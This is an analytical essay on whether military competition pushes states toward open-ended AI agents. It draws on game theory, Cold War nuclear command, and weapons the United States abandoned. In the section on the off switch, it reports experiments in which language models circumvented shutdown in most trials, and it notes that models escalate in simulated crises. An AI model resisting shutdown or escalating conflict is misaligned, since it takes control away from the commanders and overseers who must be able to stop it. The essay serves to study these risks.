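# Will States at Odds Demand Open-Ended AI Agents? Military Competition and the Preference for Controllable Weapons

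## What open-ended agents are and why rivalry might demand them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence for many jobs, from sorting satellite images to steering drones. The newest systems are AI agents. These programs, usually built around a large language model, break a goal into steps and carry them out with little supervision. Rickli and Knappe (2026), in *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI*, expect such agents to take on growing roles in intelligence analysis, planning, logistics and decision-making. According to Project Ploughshares (2025), in *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, the US Defense Department (also called the Department of War since September 2025) already runs a project called Thunderforge to build AI planning tools for military staffs, with contractors including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft.

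A state that fields an AI agent can give it a task with limits and an end point, or ask it to gain as much advantage as it can. Two states that fear each other have a reason to ask for more, because the rival may not hold back. But armed forces also want weapons that follow commanders' orders and stop when told to. These aims conflict, and did so long before language models existed, in nuclear command, limited wars and missile defence.

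### Autonomy and open-endedness

An open-ended agent is an AI system with orders to gain as much of something as it can, and with no point at which the task counts as done. Much of the debate about military AI instead concerns autonomy, which means acting without further human input. A system can have either property without the other.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles over an area until its sensors pick out a target, then dives into it. A commander might confine one to a single valley for forty minutes and allow it to attack only radar transmitters. After launch, it would find and strike a radar without further instruction. It would have a high degree of autonomy, but its task would be limited in area, time and type of target.

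Suppose a planning system's only instruction is to "win". It fires no weapons and only proposes plans for officers to accept or reject, so it has almost no autonomy. Software that proposes targets or plans for a human to approve is called a decision-support system. But this system's objective has no limit, because nobody has specified what counts as winning or what losses are too great. It ranks a plan with a 99% chance of victory above one with 98%, and a crushing victory above a narrow one. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats decision-support systems and autonomous weapons as separate classes for a related reason, which is that a criticism of one often does not apply to the other.

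Rickli and Knappe add the concept of agency, which they say grows with the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the goal, independent execution and adaptability. None of these four factors measures whether the goal has an end, so an agent could score high on all of them and still have orders to stop at a set time. They also observe that people still set the broad goals of present-day agents, so for now any open-ended mandate comes from a person.

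A bounded mission is a task with stated limits and a condition for stopping. It can have six kinds of limits, which the two invented systems above illustrate.

| Limit | Loitering munition | Planning system |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Silence the radars in one valley | "Win" |
| Targets | Radar transmitters only | Anything that helps |
| Area | The valley | None |
| Time | Forty minutes | None |
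| Means | One warhead | Any forces available |
| Stopping condition | A hit, a recall order or the end of the forty minutes | None |

Most real orders fall between the two columns. A mission may fix the area but leave the targets open, or fix the targets but set no time limit. Armies wrote down such limits long before they had computers, in rules of engagement that specify when, where, against whom and how soldiers may use force. Sending an autonomous weapon on a bounded mission also involves predelegation, which means the commander authorizes force in advance and the weapon later uses it without further approval.

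The limits depend more on the mission than on the machine. Wood and colleagues point out that one can seldom tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and parameters of use matter far more. The same aircraft could fly a bounded mission one day and an open-ended one the next. But a written limit is only as reliable as the machine's ability to keep to it. If jamming corrupts the munition's navigation, it may be over a different valley from the one its map shows. This would be a control failure, which means that a system acts outside what its commanders intended or that they cannot stop it.

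### Maximizing, satisficing and the off switch

The two kinds of order match an older distinction in economics between maximizing and satisficing. The classical model of rational choice assumes a maximizer, who compares every alternative and takes the best. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Herbert Simon objected that real decision makers have to search for alternatives and cannot compute all the consequences. They form an idea of how good an option must be, called the aspiration level, and stop searching at the first option that reaches it. Simon called this satisficing. For example, a house seller satisfices by taking the first offer above a fixed price, while a seller who wants the highest price the market will ever yield has to keep asking whether waiting another week would pay.

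A bounded mission borrows this structure, although Simon was concerned with the limits of calculation, not safety. An aspiration level covers only the objective and the stopping condition, so an agent ordered to silence ten radars and then stop could still silence them by means its commander would never have allowed. In Simon's account, aspirations also rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce. Simon conceded that in the long run, a chooser who adjusts this way might choose just as an optimizer would, once search costs are included. An agent that may raise its own targets after each success is therefore a poor example of restraint, and someone else has to control the threshold.

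An agent that is no longer running can do nothing more for its goal, so staying in operation is useful for most goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". If the goal has no limit, shutdown at any time would reduce what the agent can achieve. An agent with a finite goal has the same reason to keep running until its task is over, as *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) illustrates with a chess program whose only goal is to win its game.

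Researchers disagree about how far real systems follow this logic. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that even if self-preservation is useful to an agent, further assumptions are needed to show that it is likely, since the agent may also have goals, such as respect for human preferences, that outweigh its own survival. Test results are mixed. Schlatter and colleagues, whose study Thorstad reviews, gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. The three most capable models circumvented the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to comply cut that to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the behaviour. No serious harm was at stake in the task.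 The results suggest that the chance of failure depends heavily on how people write the instruction, which is less reassuring in war than in a laboratory because military staffs write orders in haste.

### The argument from competition

A military might want an open-ended agent in a weapon because an enemy who learns a weapon's limits can shelter outside the permitted area or wait until its permitted time ends. A force can still stay unpredictable within its limits by choosing at random among the permitted moves, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. But an agent without limits can also take opportunities that no planner foresaw, and limits look like a disadvantage if only the rival's agent does so.

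This worry rests on the security dilemma, a central idea in international relations. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements. Under anarchy, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond in kind. Britain, for instance, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever Britain intended. Jervis also reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared the outcomes if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both did, but left out the case in which neither built, and it recommended building.

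According to Jervis, the strongest driver is the fear of cooperating while the other side does not. A state can wait and see if it could survive a broken agreement, but not if one surprise could destroy it. This was the central issue in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "super". Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain."

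Jervis argues that the dilemma softens when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Open-ended agents make the second condition hard to meet, because a rival can count ships and photograph missile silos but cannot see the wording of a mandate inside a computer. A state that has kept its agents on bounded missions will therefore struggle to prove it. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote its first policy on autonomous weapons, made a similar point in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025. He said that as military power moves into software, states find it harder to measure one another's strength.

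The argument is common in current debate and usually focuses on speed. Scharre cites Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States should respond if competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, wrote in The Economist in March 2025 that agents could carry an attacker from first strike to decisive victory before a weaker force understood what was happening. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace organization, calls this forecast "technological mysticism". The Defense Department's 2026 AI strategy memorandum also prioritizes speed. But the need for speed supports making weapons autonomous, not necessarily open-ended. A missile interceptor that fires without human approval may still be restricted to shooting at incoming missiles for the next ten minutes. The case for open-ended weapons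 also requires showing that such limits cause states to lose wars, which neither Work's question nor Wang's forecast does.

### Do states want as much as possible, or enough?

Realists, who explain world politics by power and the absence of a world government, disagree about how much power a state should want. Kenneth Waltz's answer is "an appropriate amount". He argued in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) that power is a means, and that a state runs risks with too little or too much of it. Weakness may invite attack, while excessive strength leads other states to arm and combine against the strong one. In his view, states ultimately want security, which gives them a reason to stop seeking more power at some point.

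John Mearsheimer argues that states never reach a point where they can safely stop seeking power. In the 2006 interview *Conversations in International Relations*, he bases this on five assumptions: no authority stands above states, all great powers can do one another some harm, none can be certain of another's intentions, all want to survive, and all calculate rationally. He concludes that it is rational for them to pursue hegemony. The National Interest's review *The Best Defense* summarizes his view as implying that even powerful states will seldom believe they have enough power while others still have a significant amount.

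Mearsheimer and Waltz interpret the same main historical evidence differently. Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany all tried to dominate their regions. Mearsheimer thinks this is how great powers behave. Waltz thinks these states acted unwisely and that explaining why requires a separate theory of foreign policy, which Mearsheimer sees as a way to avoid counterevidence. All three attempts ended in defeat by a coalition, as Waltz's account would suggest. Mearsheimer concedes that the cautious version of realism may be good advice but objects that it describes states' behavior poorly.

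The dispute settles less about the demand for open-ended agents than it seems to. Even if Mearsheimer is right that states seek all the power they can get, they would not necessarily give that goal to their agents. A government bent on hegemony can pursue it through many bounded missions, and it has a strong reason to do so. Economists call this reason the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone or something to act as you want when you cannot watch everything it does. A wider mandate leaves more to watch. Mearsheimer also assumes that states act strategically, and a strategic state would weigh the risk of losing control. If Waltz is right, the case for an unlimited mandate is weaker still, because even an agent that obeyed it perfectly would bring the state more power than is safe to have.

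### A worked illustration

A simple example shows what the decision turns on. Its numbers are an illustration and estimate nothing.

Two rivals compete for a prize worth 100 to each. Each must choose between an agent on a bounded mission and an open-ended agent, without knowing the other's choice. If both choose the same type, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one chooses an open-ended agent, that side has a 70% chance. An open-ended agent has a probability p of a control failure, which reduces its owner's payoff by L whether or not the owner wins. For simplicity, bounded agents are assumed never to fail.

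Suppose the rival holds back. A state that also holds back can expect 50, half of the prize. With an open-ended agent it can expect 70 − pL. The open-ended agent is therefore the better choice if pL is below 20. Suppose instead that the rival does not hold back. Restraint now yields 30, and an open-ended agent yields 50 − pL, so the condition is again that pL is below 20. Whatever the rival does, the answer is the same. If a failure costs 200, twice the value of the prize, the open-ended agent is the better choice as long as p is below 10%. With p at 5%, the expected cost of failure is 10, and a state's own expected results are these:

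| | Rival's agent bounded | Rival's agent open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent bounded | 50 | 30 |
| Own agent open-ended | 60 | 40 |

The bottom figure is larger in both columns, so both states choose open-ended agents and end with 40 each, although both would have had 50 if both had held back. Their advantages cancel out, but the risk remains. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends heavily on the size of the advantage. If the open-ended agent wins 55% of the time instead of 70%, the gain from choosing it falls from 20 to 5, and with L at 200 the threshold for p drops from 10% to 2.5%. In general, an open-ended agent is the better choice if pL is less than the value of the prize times the added chance of winning it. If bounded agents fail too, as real ones do, only the difference between the two failure rates counts against the open-ended agent.

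This calculation leaves out harm to others. Suppose each failure also does 1,000 worth of damage to bystanders. At a failure rate of 5%, the expected damage from two open-ended agents is 100, as much as the whole prize, but the threshold stays the same. It would stay the same even if the damage fell on the rival. Each side would then lose an expected 50 to the other's agent whatever it chose for itself, so the loss would not affect its decision. Both would still choose open-ended agents, and both would end at −10.

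Richer models give related results. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who ignore safety move faster and bear the risk of disaster themselves, much as here. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes a model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which several teams race to build a transformative AI system, with a risk of disaster at the end if the winner has neglected safety. A team that cuts safety raises its chance of winning and encourages the others to cut theirs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh that also has a threshold, with two firms racing indefinitely when the risk is low and not racing at all when it is high. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) concludes, more gloomily, that rivalry forces every player below the safe level. But its formula for a state's security is only the state's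 own capability minus a multiple of the rival's. The formula omits the harm a failure would do to the state itself, so no level of danger could make restraint worthwhile.

Fear of exploitation, which Jervis stresses, changes the payoffs. Suppose that a state that held back against an open-ended rival could expect only 15 instead of 30, because it would lose more than the prize if defeated. The threshold for pL is still 20 against a restrained rival, but it rises to 35 against an unrestrained one. For any pL between the two, each state prefers to hold back if it expects the other to, and to race if it expects the other to race. This is Jervis's Stag Hunt, in which hunters catch a stag if they trust one another and otherwise chase rabbits. Inspection can help here, since a state that can see its rival holding back prefers to hold back too. When pL is below 20, inspection is not enough, because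 a state gains by cheating a restrained rival. Restraint then requires a penalty for cheating or the prospect of a long series of future dealings.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, is a Stag Hunt, which it calls a "trust dilemma". It first shows how a state could decide to race. The United States might believe that its own project has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control, and that if it abstains, there is a 20% chance that China will build the system, which it considers equally bad. It would then go ahead despite a 10% risk to human survival. The paper argues that there is a way out because war, loss of control and domestic upheaval make the race so dangerous that both governments would prefer that neither raced. Whether they would prefer this depends on how large they believe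 those dangers are, and so again on pL.

### What the cases have to show

Whether rivalry produces a demand for open-ended agents therefore depends on how much advantage they offer over equally advanced agents with bounded missions, and on how much harm their owner should expect from control failures. That harm depends on how often failures happen and who suffers the damage. Nobody has measured either the advantage or the expected harm for the agents of 2026. Past cases cannot supply the numbers, because early-warning radars and naval mines differ from language models. The cases can still show how much advantage states thought they would gain when they had to choose, and whether failures harmed those who had taken the risk.

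The same three questions apply to every case. What created pressure for a wider mandate? Which limits did the state keep, and which did it drop? Who suffered when control failed?

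## Nuclear command: weapons that must always work and never fire without orders

Governments had to decide how tightly to control their most dangerous weapons long before anyone built an AI agent. A state that relies on nuclear deterrence needs its weapons to fire whenever its leaders order it, even after an enemy has destroyed the capital. It also needs them never to fire by accident or without an order. The American political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem, and the idea is now part of official doctrine. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the US nuclear command system as resting on an "always/never rule", whose two halves are also called positive and negative control.

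The requirement that nuclear weapons always work conflicts with the requirement that they never fire without orders, because most safeguards add a step that must succeed before a weapon can fire. As an invented example, suppose an order must pass three checks, each with a 95% chance of still working after an enemy attack. All three then work only 86% of the time. Removing the checks makes retaliation more certain, but it also makes it easier for a faulty switch or a rogue officer to start a war. Even a loyal officer could fire without orders. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, includes among the dangers a field commander who fires without permission to avoid defeat. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, add a third requirement, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly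 than ordinary ones.

### Coded locks and two-person crews

A permissive action link is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents it from being armed without the right code. The United States developed these locks after inspectors visited NATO bases around 1960. At airfields in Germany and Turkey, they saw American bombs loaded on aircraft with allied pilots in the cockpit. By one account, the only sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the sentry at the German base said he would shoot a pilot who tried to leave without permission, the physicist Harold Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

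The first locks were three-digit combination locks. Later models took codes of six or twelve digits and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts, and engineers buried them inside the warhead so that a thief could not bypass them. A locked bomb is useless if the code never arrives, and the American armed forces resisted the locks for years. They eventually accepted them because the locks let them scatter weapons in a crisis, out of reach of an enemy strike, without losing control of them. Commanders on shore could not count on reaching a submerged submarine, so for decades the navy's submarine missiles had no such locks, and a launch instead required the cooperation of much of the crew.

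Crews of the Minuteman, a missile based in underground silos, had to unlock it electronically before launch. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, wrote that until 1977 the code was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable or launch a missile. Blair cites a 1973 technical manual that shows the switches normally set to eight zeros, and a launch checklist with no step for entering anything else. He also quotes the official history of Strategic Air Command, the force that ran American bombers and land-based missiles, which describes a 1977 programme to remove the code from the launch centres and end their "independent launch capability". Before then, crews evidently did not need a code from higher command, whatever the digits were.

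The two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls. Air Force Global Strike Command describes a two-stage launch for today's Minuteman III. A code enables the missile, which one officer compares to cocking a pistol, and the two-person crew then casts a "launch vote". The rule makes it less certain that the weapon can be used, since one dead or unwilling officer can keep a crew from firing. It also depends on crews obeying it. Blair writes that officers had long slept on duty, in breach of the rule, and that the Air Force ignored it. Strategic Air Command then wanted fewer crews to save money, and decided to let one officer nap during a shift. It introduced real codes in 1977 to compensate for having only one officer awake.

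### Authority given in advance

Commanders who need codes from their leaders to launch nuclear weapons cannot get them if those leaders are dead. In May 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower authorized the armed forces to use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders had authority to launch at some point between his administration and Gerald Ford's.

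This predelegation had stated conditions, but they could be very broad. A plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended narrowing it. They wanted commanders to be able to respond against one country and not the other, and to answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. The government reportedly planned to revoke at least some predelegated authority in 1976, but whether any remains is secret.

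Predelegation is attractive mainly because it defeats decapitation, a strike that kills a country's leaders or cuts them off from their forces. It is also nearly free, whereas communications that could survive every conceivable attack would be ruinously expensive. A president can make the conditions as strict as he likes and take control back once contact returns, at least in theory. But an officer who may have to act alone must hold everything needed for a valid order. Feaver and Geers point out that the same officer could then issue an unauthorized order that looked valid to everyone further down the chain. The more fully predelegation ensures that weapons can be used when needed, the more it relies on a few people's integrity to prevent unauthorized use.

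Those people might also understand their task more broadly than the president did. General Curtis LeMay, then head of Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Striking first on suspicion of an attack is a different mission from retaliating after one, and it could start the war that the threat of retaliation was supposed to deter, which makes this a severe form of the principal-agent problem.

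Eisenhower worried especially about allies. Feaver and Geers think the case for predelegation is strongest for defensive weapons such as nuclear-tipped air defence missiles, which must be fired quickly and are less likely to provoke escalation because they would explode mostly over the United States and Canada. An American commander's mistake would therefore have harmed Canadians too. At a meeting in June 1958, Eisenhower recalled Clausewitz's view that war is a political act and said that civil authorities must be expected to seek control.

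### Perimeter

One Soviet response to the fear of decapitation was Perimeter, a partly automated system that entered service in the mid-1980s and is often called the Dead Hand in the West. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) draws on the account of Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it. The leadership first had to switch the system on in a crisis. Perimeter then monitored whether sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and whether links to the General Staff still worked. If there were explosions and the links were dead, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

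Perimeter automated the detection of an attack, the transfer of authority and the sending of orders, but people still had to switch the system on and fire the command rockets. According to Hoffman, Soviet planners considered a version with no humans in it and rejected it. It is less clear how much choice the duty officers had, since they would have sat underground with standing instructions and known little beyond what the system showed them. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still in service, but outsiders do not know its present form.

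Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. Leaders who trust that retaliation will follow their own deaths have less reason to launch on an early and possibly false warning. The system was far from an open-ended agent. It was highly autonomous once switched on, but a single condition triggered it, and it could contribute to only one action.

### False alarms and near-accidents

On 9 November 1979, computers at the headquarters of the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Interceptor aircraft took off and missile crews went on alert. Within minutes, officers checked directly with the radar stations and satellites and found no missiles. A training tape had ended up in an operational computer. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI built to combine all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the attack for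 real, because a realistic training tape contains the same data that a real attack would produce. That would be true of an AI that relied on the same computer, but one with its own connection to the radars might have caught the error, as the officers did.

Other failures were mechanical. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and all but one of the safety mechanisms failed in one of its two hydrogen bombs. Blair quotes a 1962 Minuteman manual on a fault after which "a single error or additional malfunction could initiate a countdown sequence". Crews could block a launch for about two hours and forty minutes. Beyond that, Blair writes, they could only park a truck on the silo lid and hope that it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid slid open. He says security teams did this several times during the Cold War, sometimes because of false signs of a launch.

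None of these events led to a nuclear explosion. It is hard to judge how close they came, because we can infer little about how often the last safeguard would hold from seeing it hold once.

### When leaders loosen control

Feaver divided command systems into two types. In an assertive system, political leaders keep tight control over the weapons, for example by storing warheads separately from missiles or by holding the codes. In a delegative system, military commanders have weapons that they could use on their own. Feaver predicted that a state will delegate more as "time-urgency" increases, his term for the need to have the arsenal ready for immediate use. Time-urgency is greater if war seems likely, if the weapons or the command system are vulnerable, or if the state's strategy requires a quick response. Short warning times and fear of a decapitating strike should therefore push leaders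 to loosen control. He also predicted more delegation where relations between civilians and the military are stable, because leaders can trust their officers.

American predelegation fits the first prediction well, because it grew out of fear of a surprise Soviet attack. South Asia fits less well. Arceneaux compares India and Pakistan, which share a border, have vulnerable forces and each face a stronger rival (China, in India's case). Pakistan chose a delegative system, but India nevertheless chose an assertive one. India's warheads are mostly in civilian hands, are stored apart from their delivery vehicles and need two codes to enable them. The comparison contradicts the second prediction, because India has never had a coup attempt and Pakistan has had several successful ones. Arceneaux concludes that civil-military relations matter more than time-urgency, and that an army powerful enough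 to intervene in politics can also secure control of the weapons.

Two countries are too few to settle the matter, and they face less similar threats than the comparison suggests. Pakistan fears losing a conventional war to India and is prepared to use nuclear weapons first, while India has pledged not to. That gives Pakistan a stronger reason to have weapons ready early. But other countries also fit Feaver's first prediction poorly. China kept its warheads apart from its missiles for decades, although a Soviet or American strike might have destroyed much of its small arsenal. Britain's submarine crews can still fire without a code from London, though the Soviet threat that first justified this arrangement disappeared long ago. Short warning times push states to delegate, but politics and habit affect whether they do.

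Some states may also change their command arrangements as a conflict unfolds (Narang 2020). Pakistan appears to keep its warheads partly disassembled in peacetime and to plan to release them to field commanders in a crisis. North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 requires an "automatic and immediate" strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. Peacetime rules are therefore an unreliable guide to how much control leaders will keep in a crisis.

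### AI in warning and decision-making

Official US nuclear policy first limited AI's role in 2022, when the government promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that when he proposed such a commitment in 2021, Defense Department officials found the idea odd and asked why anyone would do otherwise. Britain and France made similar pledges.

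On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, welcomes this consensus but stresses that it is not binding. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at Biden's National Security Council, would not call it an agreement. He told ChinaTalk that the achievement was getting the same sentence into both governments' accounts of the meeting. That sentence is also narrower than the American pledge of 2022, because it covers the decision but not the information on which a leader bases it.

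Congress addressed some of the steps around the decision in Section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. In the wording Hays quotes, the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The section applies this to how weapons function, to checks that an order comes from the command authorities, and to the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action. It is a statement of policy, and the quoted wording does not ban any particular system. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with humans retaining authority.

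Hardly anyone wants a computer to decide on nuclear war, and Lin knows of no serious proposal to let one. The current dispute is about using AI for warning and advice. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) said that older, rule-based AI already helps to combine early-warning data in the American system. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, wrote a few months later that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into nuclear command. He and the workshop participants may differ mainly in what they count as AI.

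Supporters hope that AI will give leaders more time. Vaddi suggests that a system that recognized an attack sooner could give a president a few more minutes to choose between striking back and waiting. McGuire regards AI as essential to early warning and wants to reserve only the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. The workshop participants saw a risk that faster analysis would instead encourage faster decisions. They also discussed automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output despite visible reasons not to. A human in the loop who always accepts the machine's warning adds little protection. The American government had no agreed method for judging such proposals or for comparing AI with simpler ways to gain time.

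Shanahan is more concerned about systems outside nuclear command. An AI model that interprets satellite images for conventional forces could influence a nuclear decision without the president knowing that AI was involved. He considers AI agents especially risky because it is much harder to enforce what they must not do than to direct them towards a task. If so, the limits of a bounded mission are the hardest part to enforce. Language models also tend to escalate in some simulated crises, which adds to the concern.

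Predelegation could also return in a new form. Vaddi imagines a president approving one option in a war plan, after which autonomous weapons already in the area would hunt the enemy's mobile missile launchers without further approval. The United States has no nuclear weapons that work this way. McGuire would ban fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, but he expects leaders to delegate many decisions once a nuclear war has begun. Machines might then control much of what followed a human's first decision.

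### How far the precedent carries

Cold War nuclear command supports part of the argument from competition, because fear of a rival made both superpowers loosen control of their weapons. They feared being unable to act at all, as well as being weaker, and an army whose drones lose contact with their operators under jamming has a similar problem. Feaver and Geers trace predelegation to the speed of an attack, the surprise it could achieve and the specialized skill needed to respond, and they find all three in cyber conflict too. Yet even under extreme pressure, the superpowers attached conditions to the authority they delegated. A supporter of bounded missions can reasonably point out that two states that feared annihilation still competed without unlimited mandates.

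But nuclear history is only weak evidence about whether states would want agents with open-ended goals. Leaders did not have that option, and retaliation ends when the listed targets are destroyed or the weapons run out. The history is better evidence about autonomy and predelegation, because leaders argued about who might fire and under what conditions.

The stakes are also much higher with nuclear weapons than with drones. A failure in nuclear command could destroy the weapon's owner, but so could an inability to retaliate, and leaders had to weigh the two risks against each other. A cheap drone that hits the wrong truck usually does its owner little harm, so an army may tolerate a failure rate in drones that no government would accept in nuclear missiles. Armies use drones constantly and can count their failures, while nuclear planners had to estimate the danger from a handful of false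 alarms.

But lower stakes do not necessarily favour delegation. Feaver and Geers argue that leaders accepted the risks of nuclear predelegation only because the alternative was so terrible, and that cyber commanders will find it harder to make that case. Control matters less when a weapon's failures do little harm, but leaders also have less reason to give it up if they can tolerate losing an engagement. Which effect is stronger will depend on the weapon. A closer precedent for drones and cyber agents would be a weapon that armed forces use often and whose failures hurt the owner without destroying it.

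## Weapons that states gave up because they could not control them

Governments kept nuclear weapons because codes, crews and procedures gave them enough control to accept the risk. The United States abandoned several other weapons that were harder to control, including biological agents, a nuclear-powered missile and two weapons that searched for their own targets. If control was the reason, these cases are good evidence that a state will give up a military advantage to keep control of its weapons. But governments seldom drop a weapon for a single reason, and fear of losing control is a more flattering explanation than high costs or an enemy that no longer exists.

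### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate. He said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) put the decision into effect the same day. It also ended official use of the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" so that the two kinds of weapon could have separate policies.

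The declassified record partly supports Nixon's explanation. In a summary that October, National Security Council staff called biological agents "relatively uncontrollable", because nobody could be confident of confining their effects even within a large target area. A contagious agent, like self-spreading malware, has no set boundary or stopping condition. But the staff gave more space to other faults. Retaliation in kind would come too late, because a country might not notice a biological attack for some time, and its counterattack would then take more time to arrive and infect anyone. In an all-out war, nuclear weapons would probably make biological ones redundant. Stocks also decayed, and replacing sixteen tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, cost $800,000 a year. The staff concluded that lethal agents had "no clearly defined military utility". Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff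 favoured keeping only defensive research.

The same review covered chemical weapons, of which the United States held about 30,000 tons. Nerve agents act quickly enough for use on a battlefield, and retaliating with them would force an attacker to fight in masks and protective clothing too. Nixon renounced the first use of lethal chemical weapons but kept the stockpile for retaliation. Nerve agents were both easier to confine than germs and more useful, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered more. Incapacitating germs are a slightly better test, because the staff thought they might bring an advantage against a poorly defended enemy who could not escalate, if the United States used them first. Nixon gave them up anyway, but the staff had also warned of serious political damage.

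*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) describes the administration's urgent need to answer public criticism that the Vietnam War had sharpened. Nixon was pleased with the publicity and remarked that his predecessor could not have achieved such a thing. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had also sent studies to Henry Kissinger, his former colleague and Nixon's national security adviser, arguing that the weapons carried high risks and had little use. He also argued that germs could give poor countries a cheap means of mass killing, so a nuclear power had nothing to gain by showing that they worked.

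American biological weapons apparently did work by the time Nixon ended the programme. *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Ed Regis, points out that he ended it just as 25 years of effort had come to fruition. Most of the American agents, such as anthrax and tularemia, do not pass easily from person to person, so they were unlikely to cause the epidemics Nixon described. Lack of control counted against biological weapons, but it is hard to show that it was the deciding reason. The weapons added almost nothing to the chance of winning for a state with thousands of nuclear warheads, so even a small risk of failure was reason enough to do without them, whatever the rival did.

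The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections, and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes with tens of thousands of employees. Soviet scientists developed plague and smallpox as weapons, both of which spread from person to person.

Wampler reports that the Soviets suspected the Americans of cheating too. They had some grounds for suspicion. In 1964 a retired head of the American programme had claimed that spreading brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had defied Nixon's order by keeping a small stock of agents, including 100 grams of anthrax. Permitted defensive research could also conceal offensive work, because a defensive laboratory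 looks much like an offensive one. This is an example of the security dilemma that Jervis described.

In April 1979 an accident at a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 Soviet citizens. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Soviet biological weapons programme continued for more than a decade. The people in charge faced few consequences because they could hide the accident. Defectors revealed the scale of the Soviet programme from 1989 onwards, but the United States still did not resume its own, so its restraint had evidently not depended on the Soviet Union's.

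### Two weapons that searched for their targets

The Tomahawk anti-ship missile entered service with the US Navy in 1982. It could fly several hundred miles, well beyond the range of a warship's own sensors, so another source such as a patrol aircraft had to supply the target's position. By the time the missile arrived, the target had moved. If the missile found nothing at the end of its flight, it searched the whole area the ship could have reached at full speed (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). It flew a winding course, listening for a ship's radar and then using its own radar to lock on, according to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*.

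That area grows quickly. In an invented example, a missile flies at 450 knots toward a ship 250 nautical miles away that can make 30 knots. During the 33-minute flight, the ship can travel almost 17 nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 870 square nautical miles. If the sighting was already half an hour old at launch, the circle covers about 3,150 square nautical miles. Merchant ships may be inside it, and the missile could not reliably distinguish them from warships.

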